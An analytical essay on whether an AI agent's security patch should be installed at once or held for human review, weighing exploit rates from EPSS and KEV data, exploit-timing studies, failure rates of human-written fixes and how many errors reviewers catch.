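Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a 2009 model of when a vendor should release a patch. The model finds the release day that minimizes the sum of the loss from attacks and the cost of developing and verifying the patch. It treats discoveries of vulnerabilities as random events whose rate changes over time, because they cluster shortly after a product's release. The total cost falls and then rises as the patch is delayed, so the earliest possible release is not always the best one.

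A delay by the vendor also affects more people than a delay by the shop. A week of extra testing may spare every customer a bad patch, but it leaves every customer exposed for that week, and the vendor bears only part of either loss. In *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams cite a model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which an unregulated vendor releases patches less often than is best for society.

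### Learning from other people's machines

In the 2002 model, p_fail falls because other people install the patch. In *To Patch, or not To Patch?*, Jenkins, Wolters and Vaniea (2022) followed this process for two critical Microsoft patches from August 2017 that had no known problems on release. They traced the discussion across 42 web pages, including forum threads with 489 posts and comments. Administrators reported faults and compared explanations, and respected members of the community wrote summaries. Microsoft issued a correction, withdrew it, and then issued another to fix security problems that the first had introduced. Jenkins and colleagues chose the case because so much went wrong, and they say that few patches have this much trouble. But an administrator who waited could read all of this before deciding, and the only drawback was staying exposed for longer.

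How much he learns depends on the number of installations. Suppose a patch has a probability f of being faulty, and a faulty one causes a visible failure on a share s of the machines that install it. After n installations without a complaint, the probability that it is faulty is

f(1 − s)ⁿ / (f(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − f).

If f is 18%, as in the 2002 data, and s is one in a thousand, the probability that the patch is faulty falls to 7.5% after 1,000 installations with no reported problem, and to about 0.15% after 5,000. A single installation barely changes it. Waiting therefore helps only if others install the patch in the meantime, and Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. Waiting also reveals only faults that users notice. If a patch leaves the security flaw open, s is close to zero, and thousands of installations with no reported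 problem are little evidence that the patch works.

Developers still use delays of this kind. In July 2025 GitHub added a "cooldown" setting to Dependabot, its tool for updating the outside packages a project relies on. The setting lets Dependabot wait some days before proposing a new release. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted the setting. Most of those that kept it used a single general delay, usually seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions for which the researchers could find a reason.

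Cooldowns are mainly meant to guard against malicious code that an attacker has slipped into a release, whereas Beattie and colleagues worried about honest mistakes. It therefore matters less if everybody waits, because automated scanners can inspect a new release during the seven days even if nobody installs it. The study covers who uses cooldowns and how, but doesn't measure how many attacks they stop.

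The shop's agent's fix for the invoice page gets no such trial, because no other machine will run it. If the agent's patches are correct 70% of the time, the chance that this one is bad is 30% on Monday and still 30% on Thursday. Under the 2002 rule, the shop would still wait until the chance of a breach had risen to a quarter of that, which takes almost four days at an exploit rate of 2% a day. Installing the patch on day four without review would cost the shop about $315,000 on average, compared with $207,000 for installing it immediately and $250,000 for waiting for the engineer. Waiting until day four is worse than either because the shop has by then accepted most of the exposure and learned nothing about the patch.

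The only sensible times to install a fix of this kind are now and just after somebody has examined it. The better choice can change as the review gets closer. If the manager waits until Wednesday, the engineer's review is only three days away and the break-even rate has risen from 61% to 72%, so the agent's 70% is no longer high enough to justify installing the fix before the review.

The shop can also use the delay to test the patch on a copy of its server, a method Beattie and colleagues mention but set aside as effective but expensive. By replaying last week's orders on the copy, the shop can find out within an afternoon whether the patch breaks invoices. Somebody would still have to attack the copy to find out whether the patch closes the flaw. An organisation with many similar servers can use a staged rollout, patching a few first because they may reveal problems before the rest are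 patched.

### The race between exploit and deployment

The 2002 model treats the breach risk as rising without saying how quickly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* fits a curve to historical data on how long people took to write exploits. The share of vulnerabilities with an exploit on day t is

0.135 · t^0.349 · e^(−0.00079t),

which is about 13% after a day, 26% after a week and 43% after a month. If the daily chance of an attack were proportional to this share, λ would double in the first week and more than triple in the first month.

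The model assumes that half of all machines receive an available patch within about 100 days. It multiplies the share of machines without the patch by the share of vulnerabilities with an exploit to estimate the share of machines that attackers can exploit. That share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that became public before a patch existed, which made up 22% of those in the model's data. *Aftershock* (2026) similarly finds that the slowest step for Android phones is getting a finished kernel fix from Android's shared code to Google's Pixel phones.

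The curve for exploits may already rise too slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers write exploits very quickly once a vulnerability and its patch are public. That would make waiting for other users' experience riskier from the first day. In the earlier example, where the bad-patch risk starts at 100 and at first falls by 10 a day, waiting is pointless if the breach risk rises by 10 a day or more. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* considers the extreme case where every flaw is exploitable as soon as it is public, and finds that cutting the average deployment delay to a fifth would still shorten the exposure drastically.

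But every patch works in that model, so faster deployment always helps, and the model can't show when an organisation should stop and check. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* advises organisations to work out which of their safeguards are critical and which are only bureaucratic inertia. In the shop's case, the few hours the engineer spends reading the patch are a safeguard, but the rest of the five days adds no protection because the patch is only waiting for him to be free.

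### Attackers who respond to the rule

In the models so far, the exploit rate changes independently of what the shop does, but real attackers can notice which systems are open. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker and a defender who each have incomplete information about the other. When an exploit fails, the attacker becomes more confident that the defender has patched that vulnerability. After repeated failures, he drops the tactic for a while and looks for another route, weighing the value of each target against the cost of the attack and the risk of detection. The defender estimates how far the attack has progressed and chooses what to patch next within a fixed budget.

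One study compared five rules for choosing patches over 100 simulated runs on a small company network with an industrial control section. A rule based only on the standard severity score kept the attacker out in 7% of runs, and a rule that put the most valuable systems first did so in 11%. The best rule, which learned to adjust its priorities to the attacker's behaviour, did so in 21%. Patching under this rule cost $7,266, compared with $3,885 under the value-based rule, so part of its advantage may come from patching more.

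Patches always work in this simulation too, although it accounts for the downtime they cause. It implies that λ depends partly on the approval rule itself. Suppose the shop has a second server with the same flaw, and it patches the first immediately but leaves the second unpatched until the review. If the attackers who fail at the first server all turn to the second, the second server's exploit rate doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, and its break-even correctness rate falls from 0.61 to 0.45. A policy of always making a certain type of system wait can therefore make the estimate of λ that justified it too low, once attackers learn which systems wait.

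### One bad patch on many machines

All the calculations so far compare average losses, but an organisation may care about more than the average. Ioannidis and colleagues let the manager set targets for confidentiality C, availability A and security spending K, and measure the loss at any time as

ω₁(C − C̄)² + ω₂(A − Ā)² + ω₃(K − K̄)².

The bars mark the targets, and the weights ω show how much each target matters to the organisation. Because the formula squares each gap, a gap twice as large counts four times as much.

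The researchers simulated a military organisation, which gave more weight to confidentiality, and a financial firm, which weighted confidentiality and availability equally. When an unscheduled patch cost three times as much as a scheduled one, the longest wait for a patch on staff computers was 6 days for the military organisation and 10 days for the firm. For network equipment, where the flaws were more serious, the longest wait was half a day for the military organisation and three and a half days for the firm. The researchers chose the parameters after discussions with practitioners, so these figures are illustrative rather than measured. The model also assumes that patches never fail, so it yields no correctness rate.

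The squared loss is still useful for patches that can fail, because it makes large losses count for more. A company might have 100 identical servers and lose $50,000 on each one that receives a bad patch. If every server had its own fix, with an independent 10% chance of being bad, about 10 servers would fail and the company would lose about $500,000. The chance of more than 20 failures would be below one in a thousand. If all 100 servers got the same fix, the company would have a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $5 million. The expected loss is $500,000 in both cases, but the average squared loss is about nine times as large in the second.

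In general, if n servers each have a probability h of receiving a bad patch and any two failures have a correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

nh(1 − h)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the 100 servers, the standard deviation is 3 if the failures are independent and 30 if all the servers share one fix. A correlation of 0.2 between failures raises it from 3 to almost 14. Failures may be correlated even when the fixes differ, because one agent may make the same kind of mistake in many of them.

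Economists express the same preference in money. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) describes risk-averse organisations, which dislike any change that spreads out the possible results and leaves the average alone. The risk premium π is the most that such an organisation would pay, beyond the expected loss, to be rid of the uncertainty. For wealth w, a utility function u and a gamble X that averages zero, it satisfies

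u(w − π) = E[u(w + X)].

Suppose the company with 100 servers is worth $6 million and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, a common choice that makes each further dollar lost matter more than the last. With independent fixes, the risk premium is about $2,000. With one shared fix, it is about $484,000, so the company should treat an expected loss of $500,000 from bad patches as if it were a certain loss of about $984,000. An unreviewed patch therefore has to be correct more often to be worth installing.

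A breach can also hit all the servers at once, because an attacker with a working exploit for one can run it against the other 99. Risk aversion therefore also gives a reason to patch sooner. Whether risk aversion favours review overall depends on whether the outage or the breach would be larger, and a cautious manager who considers only the outage will wait too long.

The company can reduce both dangers by patching some servers now and leaving the rest until the review. Suppose patching all 100 now carries a 10% chance of losing $5 million, and leaving all 100 open until the review carries an independent 10% chance of the same loss. If the company patches 50 and leaves 50, the expected loss is still $500,000, but the chance of losing $5 million falls from 10% to 1%, and there is now an 18% chance of losing $2.5 million. An owner who cares only about the expected loss would be indifferent,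 but a risk-averse one would prefer the split, as long as an intruder on an open server can't move on to the patched ones. Patching 50 servers first also provides a trial run for the other 50, which a locally written fix otherwise lacks, though it helps only with faults that somebody notices.

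## How quickly flaws are exploited and how slowly they are closed

No public source measures λ, the daily chance that someone exploits the open flaw on one particular server. The nearest substitutes are a forecast called EPSS and a US government list called the KEV catalog. Both describe what attackers do across the internet, so the shop has to adjust them before using them.

### What an EPSS score measures

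The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every published vulnerability a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that someone somewhere will exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security teams, publishes the scores for free and updates them daily.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers built the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. Security organisations supplied records from networks of sensors and decoy machines, which mostly compare traffic with the patterns of known attacks. For each vulnerability, the developers noted whether any sensor had reported an attempt to exploit it on each day. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts on 12,243 vulnerabilities, or 6.4% of all published vulnerabilities. The developers then trained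 a model to predict such attempts from 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, including its age, its vendor and the wording of its description. Published exploit code contributed more to the predictions than any other kind of fact.

EPSS picks out dangerous flaws much better than the standard severity score. An organisation that fixed everything rated high or critical would have to fix 58% of all published vulnerabilities to cover 82% of those under attack. With EPSS it could reach the same coverage by fixing 7%. These figures show that EPSS ranks flaws well, but the break-even formula uses the probability itself, so the probabilities must also be accurate.

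The flaw in the shop's invoice page has no EPSS score. The first version of EPSS could score a private flaw and was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, but its developers gave that up to make it more accurate. Suppose instead that the flaw is in an invoice plugin that thousands of shops use, and has a CVE number and an EPSS score.

### From a 30-day score to a daily rate

If P is the probability of exploitation within 30 days and the rate is constant, then 1 − P = e^(−30λ), and so

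λ = −ln(1 − P) / 30.

A score of 0.10 gives a rate of 0.0035 a day, and a score of 0.90 gives 0.077. With the shop's other figures and a five-day wait for the engineer, q* would be 0.90 at the lower rate and 0.32 at the higher one.

These results would be right only if exploitation anywhere in the world meant a breach of the shop. Let a be the chance that attackers try this server during the month, given that they exploit the flaw at all, and let b be the chance that they then succeed. The shop's probability of a breach is P × a × b. If P is 0.90, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, this probability is 4.5%, which gives a rate of 0.0015 a day and raises q* to 0.95. The agent therefore has to be right 19 times in 20 to justify installing a patch, rather than one time in three as the unadjusted score implied.

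The shop should make this reduction before taking the logarithm. Multiplying the rate of 0.077 by a and b afterward would give 0.0038, more than twice the right answer. As P approaches 1, the formula gives ever higher rates, even though a score near 1 means only that somebody will almost certainly try the flaw on someone. An unreduced score of 0.9999 would give λ = 0.31, or about a one-in-four chance of a breach each day, which is far too high for most servers.

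The values 0.1 and 0.5 are invented, because nobody publishes a and b for individual servers. In practice, a is probably often small. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* summarises research by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, which found that people wrongly take "exploited in the wild" to mean exploited everywhere. The third version of EPSS recorded only whether any sensor had seen an attempt on a given day, not how many had. The security company VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 VulnCheck learned of 495 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited for the first time, and that its machines recorded attacks on 61 of them. This is not an estimate of a for one server, since VulnCheck runs many machines and presumably can't run every product.

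The success rate b depends on the shop's own defences. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not account for the controls in a particular environment or the damage exploitation would do. A firewall rule that blocks the attack lowers b but leaves the EPSS score unchanged. Some attempts in the sensor data may also come from researchers, whom Jacobs and colleagues could not tell apart from criminals.

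The EPSS score can also be too low. The sensors detect only attacks that match an existing pattern, and they mostly monitor machines that face the internet, so they can easily miss attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applying EPSS to your environment* gives the example of a flaw in Apple's operating systems that attackers were already exploiting while its score stayed near zero. The attack required local access to the device, which network sensors rarely observe. A low score for such a flaw is weak evidence that it is safe to delay the patch.

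The shop's server logs may be the best way to correct its estimate of a. If they show someone trying to exploit the invoice flaw every day, a is 1 whatever happens elsewhere, and the shop only has to judge whether its defences will hold until the engineer is free.

### What a KEV listing adds

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog once it has reliable evidence of an attack. A listing therefore removes most of the shop's doubt about whether attackers have ever exploited the flaw, but it leaves a and b as uncertain as before. The catalog doesn't give a rate of attack, and Jacobs and colleagues complain that it doesn't show when the attacks took place or how long they went on.

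A flaw's absence from CISA's catalog is very weak evidence that attackers aren't exploiting it. In December 2022, EPSS sensors detected activity against almost 8,000 vulnerabilities, and the catalog contained 5.9% of them. Only about half of the catalog's entries showed activity that month, either because attackers had moved on or because the sensors missed it. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's list with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, compared with 245 additions to CISA's that year. Garrity notes that CISA's entries are mostly high-impact flaws in products that US federal agencies use widely, so an invoice plugin for small shops could be under heavy attack without ever being listed.

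### From disclosure to the first known attack

Recent figures for the time to exploitation range from minus seven days to 80 days, but they measure different things, as the table shows. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports the figure of minus seven days from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Garrity gives 80 days for the first half of 2026, and *SoK* finds a median of two to five days.

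| Source | Flaws counted | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Release of the patch | Mean of about −7 days |
| Garrity | Flaws of any age first seen exploited in 2025 | Publication of the CVE | Median 120 days; 29% on or before day 0 |
| Garrity | The same, first half of 2026 | Publication of the CVE | Median 80 days; 23% on or before day 0 |
| *SoK* | Flaws CISA listed within 90 days of publication, 2022 to 2026 | Publication of the CVE | Yearly medians of 2 to 5 days; 24% to 30% on or before day 0 |

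Mandiant's figure is negative because many of the flaws are zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. An average can fall below zero even if most owners have some time to act. If attackers exploit two of ten flaws 60 days before the patch and the other eight 6 days after it, the average is about −7 days. The number of zero-days has not risen sharply. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track them for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

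Fast patching is still useful even if flaws are exploited, on average, before their patches are released, because more attackers can start exploiting a flaw afterwards. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in July 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch was released, and three more did so afterwards. Servers that had not been attacked by then still benefited from an immediate patch.

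*SoK*'s median is much shorter than Garrity's, mainly because *SoK* leaves out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after publication, while Garrity includes attacks on old flaws. The start date is also imprecise. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that treating the CVE date as the moment of disclosure is a simplification.

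It is unclear whether attackers are getting faster. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, and later went below zero. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* counts 146 high- or critical-severity flaws newly disclosed and exploited in 2025, up from 71, and reports that CISA listed flaws sooner after publication. *SoK* finds no trend in the time to a CISA listing since 2022. Garrity's drop from 120 to 80 days may not mean that attackers sped up, because a flood of new CVEs would lower the typical age of an exploited flaw even if attackers worked at the same speed. About 200 vulnerabilities per half-year cohort now reach his list within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

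### Why these times overstate the rate

These datasets contain only exploited flaws, but attackers exploit few of the flaws that are published. Bettini (2026), also of VulnCheck, puts the confirmed share at 1% for 2025. If 1% of flaws are exploited and half of those are attacked within five days, a flaw picked at random has a 0.5% chance of attack in that time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.001 a day. Ignoring the 1% share would give the shop's plugin a 50% chance, or a λ of 0.14 a day. The shop's q* would be 0.97 with the lower rate and 0.23 with the higher one, before any reduction for its own server.

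Garrity's counts give a more direct estimate. His 495 newly exploited flaws equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same half-year, which implies about 35,000 CVEs. If about 200 of these were attacked within 31 days, that is 0.6% of them, or an average exploitation rate, counting attacks anywhere, of a little under 0.02% a day. The true rate is higher because evidence of attacks often surfaces late, but it would have to be a hundred times higher to reach the 2% a day assumed for the shop. That assumption suits a shop that attackers are likely to target soon, but it is far too high for an ordinary flaw that has just received a CVE number.

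*SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover 5.7% of unpublished, privately held zero-days each year. If that risk is spread evenly over the year, each flaw has a 0.00016 chance of being rediscovered on a given day. Even if every rediscovery led to a breach, the agent would have to be right 99.5% of the time before the shop should skip a five-day review. But AI systems that search for flaws have probably made rediscovery more common. *SoK* counts 89,749 new CVEs in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. An outsider could also find the flaw in the original invoice page by probing it.

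### How long flaws stay open

Organisations are taking longer to repair the flaws that matter most. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's annual breach report fully repaired only 26% of the KEV-listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Since only 26% of the flaws were fully repaired, the 43-day median may cover only completed repairs, in which case the typical flaw stayed open longer. CISA now gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

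According to CISO Platform, the median number of KEV-listed flaws an organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the underlying data, more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys gave to Verizon. Abbasi counts each flaw on each machine separately. Of these instances, 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% had no prospect of closing soon.

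Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. The figures probably differ because Abbasi counts each instance of a flaw, while Verizon counts a flaw as closed only when every instance is repaired. If a company patches 90 of its 100 machines in nine days and the last ten in week seven, most instances close quickly, but for more than six weeks an attacker can still exploit the flaw on any unpatched machine.

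None of these figures measures the review delay T. According to Abbasi, Verizon's analysts suggest there may be a limit to how fast repair can go when it depends on human triage, scheduled maintenance windows and approval. He concludes that organisations need autonomous repair. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the data do not show how much of the delay comes from approval.

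*SoK* cites measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates, which install without asking the user, reached half the machines in 27 days, while updates that users had to install themselves took 41 days. If the programs were otherwise similar, removing the human decision saved two weeks, and the remaining 27 days had other causes. The users were deciding whether to install updates that vendors had already released, so the comparison doesn't measure how long an engineer takes to review new code.

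T should include only the time that skipping approval would save. Suppose the engineer can approve the patch in five days, but the shop restarts its server only in a maintenance window ten days from now. Skipping approval then saves no time, so T is zero, q* is 1, and the shop has no reason to skip the review even if the agent is excellent. An organisation that wants to benefit from automated patches may have to change its maintenance schedule first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks, which suggests that approval is not the only obstacle for most of them.

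T can also be much longer than five days. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws from researchers to vendors, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. *SoK* also finds that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that programmes reported to them in bulk. For many of these flaws, the alternative to an unreviewed patch is months without any patch. At the modest rate of 0.0015 a day, a wait of 100 days gives a 14% chance of a breach, and the shop's q* falls from 0.95 to 0.52.

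### How a published patch helps attackers

Once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to narrow the search for a usable flaw. If the new version rejects order numbers that contain a semicolon, he has a good idea of what to send to the old one. He can test his exploit on his own copy of the old version until it works, then use it on every server that still runs that version. λ therefore rises for everyone who hasn't installed the patch, even though their own systems haven't changed.

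AI can now develop exploits quickly. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has restricted to selected partners, wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours, according to *SoK*. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public at the time of each release. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Most attempts failed, but an attacker can keep trying if each failure uses only some computing time.

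These are demonstrations, and records of real attacks do not yet show a similar change. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE, compared with the usual one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. *SoK* suggests that attack times may have stayed stable because defenders absorbed more and worse flaws without slowing down, or because attackers do not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogs record.

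AI could also multiply the attacks that follow the first known attack on a flaw without changing when that first attack happens, which is what the datasets measure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that a shortage of skilled people has so far limited attackers more than a shortage of vulnerable targets, so many poorly defended companies were never worth the effort. If AI reduces the effort each additional attack takes, attackers can target small shops too. In the shop's calculation, this raises a, the chance that attackers try this particular server. With P at 0.90 and b at 0.5, increasing a from 0.1 to 0.5 raises λ from 0.0015 to 0.0085 a day and lowers q* from 0.95 to 0.78, even if the median time to exploitation stays the same.

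### Reviewing a fix in public

If an open-source project reviews a fix in public, the review can reveal the flaw to attackers. Suppose an agent sends the maintainers of the invoice plugin a patch for a flaw that nobody else knows about, and λ for a shop using the plugin is 0.0002 a day. If the maintainers review the patch privately for five days, the wait raises the shop's chance of a breach by about 0.1 percentage points, or $2,000 in expected loss. If they post it for public comment and λ rises to 0.02, the same wait raises the chance by 9.5 percentage points, or $190,000. The break-even rate for skipping the review is 0.99 when the review is private and 0.61 when it is public.

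Releasing the patch without review would also reveal the flaw, but shops could install the fix on the day attackers learned of it. During a public review, attackers can see the flaw while most users have nothing to install. Maintainers who can review security fixes privately, and publish the change together with the new version, can therefore insist on approval without giving attackers this head start. Maintainers have a much stronger reason to release first and review afterwards if their project does everything in public or if attackers already know about the flaw.

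## How often human-written fixes fail and what reviewers catch

The engineer might miss the agent's mistake, or catch it and write a replacement that is also wrong. Studies of human-written fixes suggest that both happen often enough to affect whether a patch should wait for human approval, although the studies measure bad fixes much better than mistakes that reviewers miss.

### Failure rates of human-written fixes

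Large software projects get a substantial share of their fixes wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program happen to run, the share was 39%. Developers who had never worked on the file wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and the reviewers of incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well enough either.

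The known failure rate for security patches is somewhat lower. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE number or the original fix. For 440 of the CVEs (14.2%), the changes were spread over more than a day. They read a random 50 of these by hand. The first fix left part of the flaw open in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, including 4 cases where it did both. Scaling these counts up to all the CVEs suggests that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors.

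About 11% of the fixes had at least one of the two faults. This is less than the 12% sum of the two rates because 4 fixes had both faults. The sample was so small that the figure could easily be 9% or 13%. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses faults that nobody has noticed and bad fixes that a developer repaired without mentioning the original fix.

*Incorrect bug fixes*, a 2011 post on the blog swreflections, quotes another estimate, from the software-quality specialist Capers Jones. The table lists it with the others.

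| Source | Fixes counted | What makes a fix bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | All kinds of bugs in four operating systems | It is incorrect and affects users | At least 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Li and Paxson | Security flaws in 682 open-source projects | A later change had to complete or repair it | About 11% |
| Gu and colleagues | Bugs in three Java projects | It misses some triggering inputs or breaks other ones | 9% |
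| Beattie and colleagues | Vendors' security patches, 1999 to 2001 | The vendor revised or withdrew it | 18% |
| Capers Jones | Software repairs in general | It adds a new defect | 7%, and over 20% in very complex code |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies define a bad fix. Yin and colleagues count fixes that simply fail to work, which Jones leaves out, and they studied some of the most complicated software in use. In Li and Paxson's data, security patches are also shorter than other fixes, with a median of 7 changed lines against 16, so there is less to get wrong. But their method finds only some of the bad fixes, and they leave open whether security fixes are more or less risky than others.

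More recent work doesn't update these rates. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give 12% as the share of bad security fixes, but they take that figure from an older study, apparently Li and Paxson's, and they finished their own work in 2022. They also closely examined 26 faulty security fixes in Linux. Some developers had stopped the crash but missed its cause. Others had understood the cause but overlooked the same mistake elsewhere, including one who corrected several file systems but forgot tmpfs. Others made a mistake in the fix itself. One cleared the same field twice and left the neighbouring field uninitialised, which leaked data for more than four years before anyone noticed.

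An overlooked copy of the flaw is especially hard for a reviewer to spot because it isn't in the lines that the patch changes. If the shop's refund page builds its command the same way as the invoice page, an engineer who reads only the agent's changes will approve a correct fix to the invoice page and miss the flaw in the refund page.

Incomplete fixes also go uncorrected for longer than damaging ones. In Li and Paxson's sample, developers took a median of 181.5 days to complete an incomplete fix and 33 days to repair one that had introduced an error. Most of Liu and colleagues' cases took between 50 and 200 days. This supports the earlier assumption that much of the loss from an incomplete patch comes late. It therefore also supports installing the patch first and reviewing it within days, though that policy still needs a reviewer who can see what the author missed.

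The shop's model assumed that the engineer replaces every bad patch he catches with a working fix. If his replacement instead fails with probability g, and then does as much harm as the original patch, each catch is worth only (1 − g)B, and d in the formula becomes d(1 − g). The shop's q* then falls from 0.61 to 0.58 if g is 11%, and to 0.55 if g is 24%. His failure rate could be higher than either, because a second person checked many of the fixes in these studies and no one would check his.

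The human rates leave out faults that nobody has found, whereas researchers who test AI patches go looking for faults. The human rates are therefore not a reliable pass mark, and an agent that is right 89% of the time is not necessarily equal to a person. The comparison would be fair only if someone examined both sets of patches in the same way.

### What share of bad patches reviewers catch

To measure d directly, a researcher has to give reviewers patches with known faults without telling them what the faults are. Records of ordinary reviews are easier to get, but they show only what reviewers objected to, so they leave out the faults reviewers missed.

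The Linux kernel has unusually good records of patch review. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the histories of 6,946 fixed kernel bugs reported by syzbot, Google's automated testing service. A kernel developer posts a patch to a mailing list, reviewers criticise it, and the developer posts new versions until a maintainer accepts one. Developers posted more than one version for 1,099 of the bugs. Between one version and the next, reviewers raised correctness in 42.1% of cases and an incomplete fix in 26.6%. They also raised the wording of the accompanying message in 40.2%, so a new version doesn't necessarily mean the old fix was faulty. Bai, Zhang and colleagues sorted the comments by keyword, so these percentages are approximate.

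Some of these reviewers knew things that weren't in the bug report. In one case the report pointed to a locking problem, but the accepted fix changed a different file so that the kernel finished setting up a network tunnel before other code could use it. Careful review can be slow. One file system fix that ended up two lines long took five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days.

A rough value for d comes from comparing the errors that kernel reviewers caught with the errors that other studies found after release. Bai, Zhang and colleagues recovered discussions for about 5,000 of the bugs. Among the 1,099 with several versions, developers revised 25.4% because of a correctness problem and 16.5% because the fix was incomplete. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, that is between 279 and 460 patches, or 5.6% to 9.2% of the 5,000. Suppose that a further 11.1% to 24.4% of fixes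 were bad and got through, which are Li and Paxson's rate and the top of Yin and colleagues' range. Then the share of bad patches that reviewers caught lies between

5.6 / (5.6 + 24.4) = 0.19

and

9.2 / (9.2 + 11.1) = 0.45.

The higher figure may be too low, because comments about memory safety or race conditions can also concern real errors. Counting every revision that followed someone else's comments as a caught error would raise d to 0.59, but that is surely too generous.

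A range of 0.2 to 0.6 is therefore defensible for the share of errors that an ordinary review catches, but the evidence for it is weak. The caught and missed errors come from different patches and different years, although nearly a third of Li and Paxson's CVEs affected the Linux kernel. The counts of missed errors are minimums, which suggests that the true share is towards the lower end. The shop's engineer may also lack the specialist knowledge of kernel reviewers, and the 0.6 assumed for him so far is at the top of the range.

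A reviewer looking specifically for security flaws may do better. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code in which a mathematical solver had proved a vulnerability, and asked the model that wrote each piece to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (78.7%). CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found nothing in the same collection. But all of the code was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, and the experiment didn't measure how many good patches these reviewers would have rejected.

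Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that a commercial AI reviewer did much worse. It frequently missed serious flaws such as SQL injection, which is closely related to the command injection on the shop's invoice page, and commented mainly on style and spelling. The product may well have improved since. The two results may also differ because the other models were told to look for vulnerabilities, while Copilot was doing a general review. If so, the shop should at least tell its engineer what kind of flaw the patch is supposed to fix.

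Human experts can see differences between patches that tests don't reveal. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) had experts compare plausible patches from two AI systems for 144 vulnerabilities, without telling them which system wrote each patch. The experts preferred one patch in 107 cases. Wang and colleagues describe expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for the number of vulnerabilities now waiting. Their experiment doesn't give a value for d, because nobody had an independent way to establish which patches were correct.

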